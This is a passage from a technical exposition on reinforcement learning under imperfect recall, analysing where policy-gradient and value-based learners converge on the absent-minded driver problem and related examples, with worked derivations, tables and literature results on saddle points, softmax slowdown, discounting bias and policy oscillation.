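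This works for any decision tree. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and chance probabilities. Its derivative equals the probability times the sum of the scores, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging payoff times this sum over episodes therefore gives the derivative of the expected payoff. An action probability that occurs twice in the product has two scores in the sum.

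Single episodes can push the policy in surprising directions. At p = 2/3, a trip that ends at home gives an estimate of 4 × (1.5 − 3) = −6, which makes continuing less likely. A trip that ends at the motel gives +3. Motel trips are twice as common, so the two effects cancel on average. The estimate still has a standard deviation of about 3.5 at the optimum, so with a fixed step size p keeps fluctuating around 2/3, and the step size has to shrink gradually for p to settle there.

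The learner must add the terms for an episode's visits, not average them. If it divides each episode's estimate by the number of decisions in that episode, the average estimate for the driver becomes 2 − 3p. This is still zero at p = 2/3, but only because an early exit has a payoff of 0. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change the best plan, but it makes this learner settle at p = 1/2. Dividing by the total number of decisions in a large batch of episodes is harmless because it only rescales the step.

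*Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar, 2018) extends the policy-gradient theorem and its convergence guarantees to partially observable environments, for policies that use only the current observation.

### Why the slope measures one-off deviations

A change in the parameter alters the policy at every visit to an information set, whereas a causal deviation alters one action at one visit. The two are nevertheless closely connected. Let x_a be the probability of action *a* in information set *I*, and treat each such probability as a separate variable. The derivative of the expected payoff with respect to x_a follows in five steps:

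1. The expected payoff is the sum, over all complete episodes, of the episode's probability times its payoff. The factor x_a appears in that probability once for every time the episode takes action *a* in *I*.
2. By the product rule, the derivative has one term for each appearance, with that factor removed.
3. Take an appearance at decision point *h*. The remaining factors are the probability of reaching *h* and the probability of completing the episode after *a* at *h*.
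4. Summing over all episodes that take *a* at *h*, weighted by their payoffs, gives P(h)·Q(h, a). Here Q(h, a) is the value of taking *a* once at *h*, as in Taylor's theorem.
5. Summing over the decision points in *I* gives ∂U/∂x_a = Σ P(h)·Q(h, a).

The sum of P(h) over the information set is its visit frequency, and dividing each P(h) by it gives the thirding probabilities, so

∂U/∂x_a = visit frequency of *I* × expected payoff of one causal deviation to *a* under thirding.

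At p = 2/3, the driver's visit frequency is 5/3 and both actions are worth 8/5 under thirding, so both derivatives are 8/3. For any p, the derivative for continuing minus the derivative for exiting is 4 − 6p, as before.

Tewolde and colleagues proved this identity in 2023 and credited earlier versions to Piccione and Rubinstein and to Oesterheld and Conitzer. They also noted that making an action slightly more likely at every visit is a very small evidential deviation, and that its main effect comes from departures at single visits, as in Taylor's proof.

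The learner gets the thirding weights without forming any belief, because each junction contributes terms to the learner's estimates in proportion to how often the driver reaches it. The derivation assumes that the policy affects an episode only through the actions of its instances. A predictor that reacts to the policy in some other way adds a term that REINFORCE leaves out.

### Where the climb can stop

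At a first-order optimal point, also called a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, no small permitted change in the probabilities raises the payoff at a positive rate. The probabilities in each information set must add up to one, so a permitted change moves probability from one action to another in the same set. The payoff then changes at a rate equal to the difference between its derivatives with respect to the two actions' probabilities. At a KKT point, every action played with positive probability therefore has the highest derivative in its information set.

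This condition is equivalent, by the identity, to requiring every action in use to be a best causal deviation under thirding. If the policy never reaches an information set, all the derivatives there are zero and both conditions hold trivially. The per-instance solutions are therefore exactly the KKT points of the planner's problem, which is a theorem by Tewolde and colleagues. A learner that climbs the planner's objective is thus guaranteed only to reach a per-instance solution, even though its training never rewards the interests of a single instance.

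The guarantee also depends on small steps. In an ordinary fully observed problem, moving a policy any distance towards the actions that currently look best improves it. *The act of remembering* (2020), a study of learners with external memory, points out that for memoryless policies this holds only for small changes, a result it credits to Jaakkola and colleagues. In the driver's problem, for example, continuing looks better than exiting at *p* = 1/2, and a small increase in *p* raises the payoff, but switching all the way to "always continue" lowers it from 1.25 to 1.

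The same reasoning applies when the instances are copies acting side by side, as a team with a shared policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that if no small change to the shared policy helps the team, then no single member can help it by deviating, however large the deviation. In one example, two identical taxis can each serve people going home or people going to work. The team earns 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. The best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average, and neither taxi can improve on this alone.

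The converse is false. If each group needs both taxis, and matching choices earn 1 while different choices earn 0, tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst shared policy. A gradient learner would move away from it after the slightest disturbance. Emmons and colleagues also proved, for a broad class of games, that a locally optimal shared policy that randomises stops being locally optimal once the members may have different policies. In the first example, taxis trained with separate parameters could specialise and earn 2, which copies sharing one policy cannot do.

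### A trap on the driver's road

Even a policy that is stable under small changes can be far from the best plan. The forum objector's version of the driver's problem, with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, is an example. Its expected payoff is

U(p) = 1 − p + 2p²,

and its slope is 4p − 1. The slope is negative below p = 1/4 and positive above it. A learner that starts below 1/4 becomes less and less likely to continue and ends up always exiting, for a payoff of 1. A learner that starts above 1/4 ends up always continuing, for a payoff of 2. At 1/4 itself the slope is zero, but any disturbance sends the learner one way or the other.

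Continuing is worthwhile only if the driver does it twice, which a learner that rarely continues almost never experiences. It therefore learns from experience to exit, which makes the good outcome even rarer.

A learner that starts with a fair coin avoids this trap, but adding junctions widens the range of starting points that lead to it. Suppose there are ten identical junctions, the first exit pays 1, the other exits pay nothing, and the end of the road pays 50. If the learner continues with probability p at each junction, its expected payoff is 1 − p + 50p¹⁰, with slope −1 + 500p⁹. At p = 1/2 the slope is about −0.02, so a learner that follows the exact slope from a fair coin ends up always exiting for 1, though always continuing would earn 50.

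In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which gradient methods, and the regret-matching methods they also studied, all converge to a KKT point arbitrarily far below the best plan. One remedy is to restart from several random policies and keep the best result. This works well for the two-junction trap, where three quarters of all starting values lead to the better policy, but it helps much less when good starting points are rare.

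### Saddle points and flat corners

Some per-instance solutions are not local optima at all. At a saddle point the slope is zero, but the payoff rises in some directions and falls in others. An example in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, has an agent choose left or right twice, forgetting its first choice before the second. Right twice pays 2, left twice pays 1, and mixed choices pay 0. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of going right the first and second time, the expected payoff is

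2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Both derivatives are zero at a = b = 1/3, where the payoff is 2/3. Raising or lowering both probabilities together increases the payoff, while raising one and lowering the other reduces it. Random errors in the estimates would soon move a learner off this point, but its progress nearby would be slow. It could then end up at right-right or left-left. Left-left is a local optimum because changing only one choice gives a mismatch, so no small change helps.

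The game with actions L, C and R from the previous section has a different kind of stopping point. Playing C and then X gives the lowest possible payoff, 0, and all the derivatives at the first information set are zero. If the agent moves a small probability ε from C to an even mixture of L and R, the payoff rises to 5ε²/4. With ε = 0.01 that is only 0.000125, so a learner near this point has very little slope to follow. A learner that plays C with certainty would receive no signal, because it would never try the other actions.

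Some problems with imperfect recall have no such points. Tewolde and colleagues considered a version of the same game in which chance, instead of the agent, chooses between X and Y with equal probability. The only per-instance solution is then a mixture of L and R, which is also the best plan.

### Why softmax policies are slow near corners

In practice, learners rarely adjust probabilities directly. A softmax policy stores a number called a logit for each action, and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. This keeps every probability above zero, but it also changes the speed of learning. With a single logit for continuing, the driver's average update becomes

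p(1 − p)(4 − 6p).

The extra factor p(1 − p) is small near both deterministic policies, or corners. Converting a change in the logit to a change in p multiplies by this factor again, so p moves at a rate of p²(1 − p)²(4 − 6p). At p = 0.01 this is about 160 times slower than at p = 1/2, although the payoff slope is nearly four times as steep there. If p starts near 0, a starting value ten times smaller makes the escape from that corner take roughly ten times as long.

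Escape is even slower if success requires several unlikely choices in a row. In another driver problem from the 2024 paper, only the third exit has a nonzero payoff, so the expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p). The best plan is p = 2/3, but always exiting is also a per-instance solution, because continuing once and then exiting still yields nothing. When p starts near 0, making its starting value ten times smaller makes the escape take about a hundred times as long.

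With more than two actions, learning can at first favor a suboptimal action over the best one. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain this for a simple choice among several actions with fixed rewards. Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If the policy almost always takes the second-best action, occasional worse actions pull the average down and give the second-best action a positive advantage. Its logit can then grow faster than the best action's, because the policy almost never takes the best action.

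In their example, the three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the initial policy takes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Softmax policy gradient moves towards the action worth 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports an experiment in which a learner stayed near a suboptimal corner for about 8 million iterations. Entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness, made convergence much faster, but it also changes the objective. For the driver, it would move the final policy slightly from 2/3 towards 1/2.

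These delays can occur without any sampling error. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved this with examples that use exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. The number of iterations in these examples is the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

All of these results concern problems where the agent can tell its states apart. Softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy in those problems, but under imperfect recall it may never do so. A learner whose payoff has stopped improving may be slowly escaping a corner or may be permanently stuck at a poor per-instance solution, and it is impossible to tell which from the payoff curve alone.

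Mei and Osband's remedy reduces the weight of updates from actions that are both rare and worse than average. They prove that it reaches the best policy when each state has its own parameters, but give a counterexample where states share parameters and it stops at a suboptimal policy. Indistinguishable decision points share parameters by definition. The extreme form of the method discards every action with a negative advantage. If the advantages are measured by a separate evaluator that can tell the junctions apart, only updates for continuing remain at the first junction, and only updates for exiting remain at the second. Weighted by visits, these updates balance at p = 4/7, where the expected reward is 1.31 instead of 1.33. The difference is small, but the method no longer performs gradient ascent on the planner's objective. In an image-recognition task with a shared neural network, the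 method still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient.

### What the hardness results mean for a learner

The risk of ending at a poor solution comes partly from the problem itself, since finding the planning optimum is NP-hard. In one proof, Tewolde and colleagues turn a standard logic puzzle into a forgetful decision problem. The puzzle is to find true or false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each involving three variables. In the decision problem, chance picks a clause and the agent assigns values to its three variables one at a time, seeing only the name of the current variable. The agent receives 1 if the clause is true. Some policy earns an expected payoff of 1 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

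A learner that always found the best plan within a reasonable number of episodes would therefore solve such puzzles efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Finding an approximately best plan is also hard in general. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy reaches a given target or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin of just under an eighth. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often learners succeed on ordinary problems.

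Finding a per-instance solution is easier. At high precision the problem is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search), which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Every problem in CLS has a solution because a smoothly varying quantity cannot keep improving forever. Researchers doubt that all CLS problems can be solved efficiently, but none of them can be NP-hard unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most researchers believe is false.

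| Goal | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a target payoff is reachable | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an evidential equilibrium, with a fixed number of actions per information set | PLS-complete | Efficient |
| Find a per-instance solution | CLS-complete | Efficient |

PLS is the counterpart of CLS for searches that move in discrete steps. "High precision" means that the permitted error shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. At moderate precision, gradient ascent finds an approximate per-instance solution, and the number of steps it takes grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. CLS-hardness is therefore not a great obstacle when two or three correct digits are enough.

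Rarely visited information sets pose a more practical difficulty. The 2023 proof that the problem belongs to CLS required a known lower bound on how often the agent visits any information set it can reach. The driver's problem and many standard examples have such a bound. Without one, an error at a rare decision point can be large for the instance that makes it but have almost no effect on the slope, because the slope is multiplied by the visit frequency. If a learner reaches a situation once in 10,000 episodes and loses 1 there by choosing badly, correcting the mistake raises the expected payoff by only 0.0001. The 2024 paper avoids the condition by measuring errors from the planner's point of view. Such a mistake is negligible by that measure, so an approximate solution may still contain serious mistakes in rare situations.

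### Discounting can move the stopping point

Everything so far assumes γ = 1. Most practical algorithms discount later rewards, usually in a way that no longer follows the planner's objective. The gradient of the expected discounted return discounts the rewards that follow each decision and also multiplies the update for a decision at step *t* by γᵗ, which gives later decisions less weight. Common implementations discount the rewards but omit the factor γᵗ.

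For the driver, let the first decision happen at step 0 and the second at step 1, with each exit or the motel paying at once. At the first junction, exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth γ(4 − 3p). At the second, continuing is worth 3 less than exiting, and the driver gets there with probability *p*. Without the extra factor, the average update has the sign of

γ(4 − 3p) − 3p,

which is zero at p = 4γ/(3(1 + γ)).

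| γ | Probability of continuing | Undiscounted payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Impatience cannot explain the change, because every payoff above zero arrives after the second decision. The expected discounted return is therefore γU(p), which is maximized at 2/3 for any γ above zero. Omitting the factor γ from the second term of the update gives the second junction, where exiting is better, too much influence over the probability that both junctions share. Restoring it makes the update proportional to 4 − 6p again.

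Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the common update need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, an agent earns 1 only if it makes the right choice twice in a row, and it has a separate parameter for each choice. Only the update for the first choice contains a factor of γ. If the two updates were slopes of a single function, the second parameter would have to affect the first update exactly as much as the first parameter affects the second update. These effects differ whenever γ is below 1. The driver has only one parameter, so its update is still the slope of some function, but not of one that anyone intended to maximise.

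Another of their examples shares one parameter between decisions, as imperfect recall does. The agent chooses between actions A and B twice, with γ = 0. At the first decision, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 and leads to a later reward of 100, while B gives 2 and leads to a later reward of −100. The learner ignores the later rewards and weights both decisions equally, so B's advantage of 4 at the second decision outweighs A's advantage of 2 at the first. It converges to always choosing B, for a total reward of −99, although always choosing A would give 99. This policy is the worst possible, whether judged by total reward or by the first reward alone. Nota and Thomas note that decisions regularly share a policy in this way under partial observability or when a neural network represents the policy.

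They also reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and A3C, and found that all of them omit the extra factor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed out the omission. The theorem does not directly apply to all of these algorithms, because some reuse old data, rescale the gradient or add a bonus for randomness.

With γ close to 1, the error is usually small. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) proved that the common update differs from the undiscounted gradient by at most a constant times 1 − γ. For the driver with γ = 0.99, the final probability of continuing is 0.003 below 2/3. But the constant can be large in long episodes. If the second junction comes 100 steps after the first, the driver's formula applies with γ¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, in place of γ. The learner then continues with probability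 0.36 and earns about 1.05. Nota also proved that a learner can remove the error by raising γ towards 1 during training, if 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the step size. The undiscounted gradient then tends to zero, so the driver's probability of continuing tends to 2/3.

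## Where does value-based learning end up?

A value-based learner chooses actions using estimates of their returns rather than by following a gradient. Its final policy therefore depends on what those estimates measure when one observation covers several decision points, and on how the learner computes them. Monte Carlo credit uses the return the learner received after the action, while bootstrapping, as in Q-learning, uses the next reward plus the learner's own estimate of the return after that.

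When an agent can tell its situations apart, Monte Carlo and bootstrapping learners both reach the best policy under reasonable conditions. In the absent-minded driver problem, Monte Carlo estimates of the two actions' values are equal at the planning optimum, p = 2/3, if the learner credits every visit. Bootstrapped estimates are equal at p = 1/3, where the expected payoff is 1 instead of 4/3. Many value-based learners cannot settle at either point, because their rule for choosing actions switches abruptly from one action to the other.

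### What the estimates measure

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) studied standard learners that treat each observation as a complete description of the situation. Their simplest example has two hidden states that look the same, and two actions. In either state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other loses R and leaves it in place. The actions swap roles between the states, so an agent that could see the state would alternate actions and earn R at every step.

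A memoryless agent with a deterministic policy always takes the same action, so it earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its return is at most −8, compared with an average of 0 for an agent that tosses a fair coin at each step and 10 for an agent that sees the state. These gaps grow in proportion to R, so there is no limit to how much an agent can lose by confusing two states or by not randomising.

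The example also shows what goes wrong with the estimates. Suppose the agent takes one action with probability *b*. It then spends a fraction *b* of its time in the state where that action loses, so the action earns (1 − 2b)R on average and the other action earns (2b − 1)R. Whichever action the agent takes more often looks worse. (This calculation, and those for the driver below, follow from the update rules and do not come from a published source or an experiment.)

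Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning with a fixed exploring policy converges to the solution of

Q(X, a) = Σ P(s | X, a) · [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(X′ | s, a) · max Q(X′, a′)].

Here X is an observation, *s* ranges over the hidden states behind it, X′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the next action a′. P(s | X, a) is the fraction of the time that the hidden state is *s* when the agent observes X and takes action *a* during training. The way the agent explores affects the final estimates because it determines how often each hidden state occurs. In a fully observed problem, it would have no effect on them as long as the agent kept trying every action.

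The last term in the equation causes a separate problem. It values the next observation by averaging over all the situations that produce it, regardless of how the agent got there. TD(0), a bootstrapping method that estimates the value of each observation under a fixed policy, has the same fault. In another of their examples, two observations both lead to a third without any reward. The third covers two hidden states, only one of which leads to a reward of 2. One of the first two observations always leads to the valuable state and the other does not, but TD(0) gives both the same value, whereas averaging complete returns would give them different values.

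Even correct values would not determine which policy is best. In a fully observed problem, some policy maximises the value of every state. Singh and colleagues showed that under partial observability there may be no policy that does this for every observation. Changing the policy alters both the value of each hidden state and the mix of hidden states behind each observation. In one of their examples, the agent has only one real choice, and making one action more likely raises the value of one observation while lowering the value of another. They proposed judging a policy by its average reward per step. For problems that end, one can instead use the expected return from the start of the episode.

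### One player for each observation

*An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) treats the learner as a team of players, one for each observation. Each player chooses the action for its own observation and adjusts its choice based on the payoff, without knowing that the other players exist. This description of a learner goes back to the 1960s. In fully observed problems, the equilibria of the game are exactly the best policies, but under imperfect recall there can also be equilibria that are not the best policies.

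Their main example has two decisions, A and then B, each between actions 0 and 1. There is no reward until after B, when the payoff depends on both actions:

| Action at A | Action at B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent at B has forgotten what it did at A. The best plan is to take action 1 both times. Taking action 0 both times is also an equilibrium, since changing the action only at A lowers the payoff from 1 to 0 and changing it only at B lowers it to −2. The policy-gradient learner got stuck in the same kind of suboptimal equilibrium at left-left.

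Whether the best policy is stable depends on how the learner scores its actions. Pendrith and McGarity call a policy a learning equilibrium if the learner would keep it after replacing each of its value estimates with the value expected under that policy and learning method. A learner cannot converge to the best policy unless that policy is a learning equilibrium. Pendrith and McGarity prove that the best memoryless policies are learning equilibria if the learner uses Monte Carlo credit assignment, counts only the first visit to each observation, and does not discount.

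This result fails in the two-decision example when the learner bootstraps. Both actions at A lead to B without reward, so one-step Q-learning gives both the estimated value of B, and the learner ends up taking each about half the time. At B, action 0 is then worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and action 1 is worth (−2 + 2)/2 = 0. Even a learner that started with the best plan therefore switches to action 0 at B, and its average payoff falls from 2 to 0.5. The argument assumes that noise breaks the tie at A equally often each way, but the split doesn't have to be exact, because the learner prefers action 1 at B only if it takes action 1 at A more than three times in five.

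Pendrith and McGarity proved a conjecture by Singh and colleagues that Q-learning does not in general find the best deterministic memoryless policy. Looking further ahead before bootstrapping does not help in general, because one can insert extra steps between A and B until the learner's horizon is again too short.

Many practical learners blend the two kinds of credit, using a parameter λ that runs from 0 for one-step bootstrapping to 1 for complete returns. Pendrith and McGarity showed that any λ below 1 can lead the learner to the wrong choice. In their example, an episode starts at A or B with equal probability. At A, the agent can stop for a guaranteed reward or continue to C. Episodes that start at B also pass through C. The reward after C is 1 if the episode started at A and 0 if it started at B, so the average value of C is at most 0.5. With λ = 0.9, continuing from A is valued at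 no more than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If stopping gives a reward of 0.97, the learner stops, although continuing would give 1.

Discounting also breaks the theorem, even with complete returns. For example, two starting points may lead to the same final choice, with one route a step longer. The planner discounts the payoff from the longer route more heavily, while the player making the final choice discounts only from its own decision. This mismatch is the value-based counterpart of the omitted factor γᵗ in common policy-gradient methods. The published conference version, *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains* (1998), also concludes that only undiscounted Monte Carlo credit preserves the stability of the best policies.

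### The driver under each kind of credit

None of these examples involves absentmindedness, because no episode passes through the same observation twice. The driver's trips do, because the two junctions look the same. The learner keeps one estimate for continuing and one for exiting, and both junctions contribute to each.

Take Monte Carlo credit first, with every visit counted. For each trip, the driver continues at the first junction with probability *p* and then expects 4 − 3p. The driver continues at the second junction with probability p² and gets 1. The average return after continuing is

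[p(4 − 3p) + p²] / (p + p²) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).

Exits at the first junction return 0 and exits at the second return 4. A fraction p/(1 + p) of all exits happen at the second junction, so the average return after exiting is 4p/(1 + p). The two estimates are equal when 4 − 2p = 4p, which gives p = 2/3. Both are then 8/5, which is also the value a thirder at a junction assigns to each action.

This agreement is general. Every-visit Monte Carlo weights each decision point by how often the agent visits it, and credits a single action with what followed under the current policy. This is equivalent to evaluating a causal deviation under thirding. For the driver, the gap between the estimates for continuing and exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the policy-gradient learner's slope divided by the expected number of visits. Every planning optimum is a per-instance solution, so these estimates never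 give the learner a reason to leave one.

SARSA is a bootstrapping method named after the state, action, reward, state and action it uses in each update. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* gives the update rule, which moves the estimate for an action towards the reward plus the estimate for the action the agent takes next. Q-learning instead uses the highest estimate among the actions available next.

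Exiting always ends the trip, so its estimate is still E = 4p/(1 + p). Continuing from the first junction brings no reward, and SARSA credits it with the estimate for whatever the driver does next. Continuing from the second brings 1. If C is the estimate for continuing, then on average

C = [pC + (1 − p)E + p] / (1 + p),

which simplifies to C = p + (1 − p)E. The two estimates are equal when E = 1, so p = 1/3. (They are also equal at p = 0, where both are zero, but a slight chance of continuing is then enough to make continuing look better.)

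SARSA undervalues continuing because its estimates don't distinguish between the two junctions. A driver who has just continued from the first junction is at the second, where exiting is worth 4. But SARSA uses the average value of exiting at both junctions, which includes exits into the disastrous area. At the planning optimum, it values continuing at 1.2 and exiting at 1.6, and so pushes the driver towards exiting. Q-learning has the same balance point. Whenever its estimate for continuing is the higher one, that estimate is exactly 1, and the estimate for exiting exceeds 1 once *p*, the probability of continuing, rises above 1/3.

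A learner that scores single actions but counts only the first visit learns to continue every time. The first visit is always at the first junction, where exiting returns 0 and continuing returns 4 − 3p, which is at least 1.

| Credit | Estimate for continuing | Estimate for exiting | Estimates favour | Payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, every visit | (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) | 4p/(1 + p) | p = 2/3 | 1.33 |
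| SARSA | p + (1 − p)E | E = 4p/(1 + p) | p = 1/3 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo, first visit only | 4 − 3p | 0 | p = 1 | 1 |

### What the first-visit theorem compares

The last row seems to contradict Pendrith and McGarity's theorem, which implies that the planning optimum is a learning equilibrium under first-visit Monte Carlo credit without discounting. At p = 2/3, however, a first-visit learner values continuing at 2 and exiting at 0.

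The explanation is that the proof does not use Q(s, a), which the paper defines as the expected return from taking action *a* on the first visit to observation *s* and following the current policy from then on. The proof instead compares the value of *s* under two complete policies that differ only at *s*, each followed at every visit. The difference between these values, multiplied by the probability of reaching *s*, equals the difference in expected return from the start of the episode. If the current policy is the best one, no alternative can give *s* a higher value.

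The driver reaches a junction on every trip, so the value in the proof is U(*p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3. The theorem therefore rules out gains from an evidential deviation, but the learner in the table responds to the value of a causal deviation at the first visit. The two deviations are equivalent if no episode visits an observation more than once, and the theorem then applies to the learner too. All of Pendrith and McGarity's own examples meet this condition.

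The mismatch can occur even when policies are deterministic. Suppose the first exit gives a reward of 2, the second gives 3, and the end of the road gives 0. The best deterministic policy is to always exit. A first-visit learner following this policy would estimate a value of 3 for continuing once and then exiting, so it would abandon the policy.

Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, resolved the discrepancy by redefining action values. The value of an action at an observation becomes the expected return if the agent takes that action every time the observation occurs, with rewards discounted from the start of the episode. Perkins proved that a deterministic policy is then greedy with respect to its own action values exactly when changing its action at any single observation would not improve it. With this definition, the positive result also holds with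 discounting.

To learn such values, the algorithm runs whole episodes in which it takes a chosen action every time a particular observation occurs and otherwise follows its policy. For the driver, it would estimate 1 for continuing and 0 for exiting, and so settle on always continuing. That is the best deterministic policy, but the algorithm does not search over randomized policies.

Value-based learning can also stop at a policy that would improve only if the agent changed its choices at several decision points together. Perkins tested this in a small maze where the agent could see only whether the squares to its left and right were open. All 100 runs of a memoryless learner reached the same policy, worth 0.24. When the agent could also use its previous observation, 75 runs reached a policy worth 0.62 and the other 25 stopped at one worth 0.30.

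### Why greedy learners keep switching

A balance point helps only if the learner can stay there. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the higher estimate except on a small fraction ε of occasions, when it explores. The driver therefore has only two possible policies, for example p = 0.95 when continuing has the higher estimate and p = 0.05 when exiting does, and cannot choose p = 2/3.

Value-based learning cannot settle on either of the available policies. With Monte Carlo credit for every visit and p = 0.95, the estimates tend towards 1.08 for continuing and 1.95 for exiting, so the learner switches to exiting. With p = 0.05, they tend towards 3.71 for continuing and 0.19 for exiting, so it switches back to continuing. SARSA's estimates are also higher for exiting in the first case and for continuing in the second.

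The switching does not average out to anything close to the best mixture. If the learner takes small steps and changes its policy only between trips, both estimates stay near 1.08. It then favours continuing on about 91 per cent of trips and earns about 1.01 per trip. Switching between trips, like tossing a coin in the bar, cannot earn more on average than the better of the two policies, which earns 1.09.

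Researchers call this policy oscillation. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "chattering" only for cases where the estimates converge while the policy keeps changing, as happens here when the step size shrinks. The estimates lie on the boundary between two regions, each with its own greedy policy, and following either policy moves them toward the other region.

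Perkins proved that this can happen for every λ, including complete returns. The example resembles the driver's problem. The learner moves twice from decision points that look identical, and making two different moves earns more reward than making the same move twice. If the learner mostly repeats one move, the other move occurs mainly in the higher-reward sequences and so looks better. For any small fixed exploration rate, the learner alternates between the best and the worst deterministic policies. The proof refuted Pendrith's conjecture that a λ close enough to 1 would prevent the problem.

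A learner that bootstraps can fail to settle on a policy even without absentmindedness. In Perkins's other example, the agent has one real choice. The first option passes through an intermediate step before reaching observation C and a reward of 1. The second leads straight to C, but in a different hidden state, where the reward is −1. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of exploring, a learner that favours the first option gives C a value of 0.8. It then estimates 0.65 for the first option and 0.72 for the second, because the second reaches C sooner. After it switches to the second, the value of C falls to −0.8 and the first option looks better because it delays the loss, so the learner switches back. With Monte Carlo credit, it would quickly settle on the first option, which always returns 0.81, while the second always returns −0.9.

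### Settling with a softmax rule

A learner can hold an intermediate policy if its action probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates. A softmax rule does this by using each action's estimate, divided by a temperature, as its logit. High temperatures make behaviour nearly random, and low ones make it nearly greedy.

Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, proved that Q-learning and Sarsa each have at least one fixed point in partially observable problems if the rule for choosing actions is continuous. The value estimates determine a policy, which determines the average values towards which the estimates move. If this mapping is continuous and takes a bounded, convex set of estimates into itself, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of estimates unchanged. The result does not cover the greedy and ε-greedy rules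 because their action probabilities change abruptly where two estimates are equal.

For the driver, the fixed points are as follows:

| Temperature | Every-visit Monte Carlo: p | Payoff | SARSA: p | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.31 | 0.47 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 0.34 | 1.02 |

With small enough steps, a learner that starts close to one of these points converges to it. As the temperature falls, the Monte Carlo learner approaches the planning optimum of *p* = 2/3, while SARSA approaches *p* = 1/3 and gets less reward. SARSA does worse when it acts less randomly, because randomness moves *p* towards 1/2, which is closer to the optimum than 1/3 is.

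A learner may fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes a small test problem in which SARSA with a softmax rule still chattered at a temperature of 0.01. At lower temperatures, a small change in the estimates alters behaviour more, and the learner more closely resembles an ε-greedy one. In *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, Perkins and Precup proved that a related method, which evaluates each policy fully before changing it, converges to a single policy, provided that behaviour does not change too sharply with the estimates. They did not guarantee that the policy would be good, and noted that a learner limited in this way may be unable to exploit an action it has correctly estimated to be better.

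Gordon proved that SARSA's estimates stay within a bounded region when they are linear functions of adjustable weights, which includes the case where several states share one estimate. The bound is too loose to show whether the policies in that region are any good.

### Convergence to the worst policy

A learner that converges may still end at the worst available policy. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example with a single choice between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth 2. Each path has two further states. The learner estimates a value for each state and chooses the path whose first state has the higher estimate, but it cannot distinguish the first state on each path from the second state on the other.

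| State | True value | Looks the same as |
|---|---|---|
| First on the left | 0 | Second on the right |
| Second on the left | −1 | First on the right |
| First on the right | 2 | Second on the left |
| Second on the right | 3 | First on the left |

Suppose the learner always goes right. It correctly learns values of 2 and 3 for the states it visits. The first state on the left then gets a value of 3, because it looks like the second state on the right, so the learner switches to the left. There it learns values of 0 and −1, and the first state on the right now gets −1. The learner stays on the left for good. Its estimates are accurate for every state it visits, but its choice depends on a state it no longer visits.

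Young and Sutton changed only the order of the rewards along each path to produce a learner that alternates between the paths forever, or one that keeps to whichever path it settles on first. They ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods on all three versions. An actor-critic method adjusts its policy by gradient steps but scores actions with learned values instead of complete returns. In the worst-case version, all three methods consistently converged to the inferior path. In the alternating version, Q-learning kept switching, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random policy.

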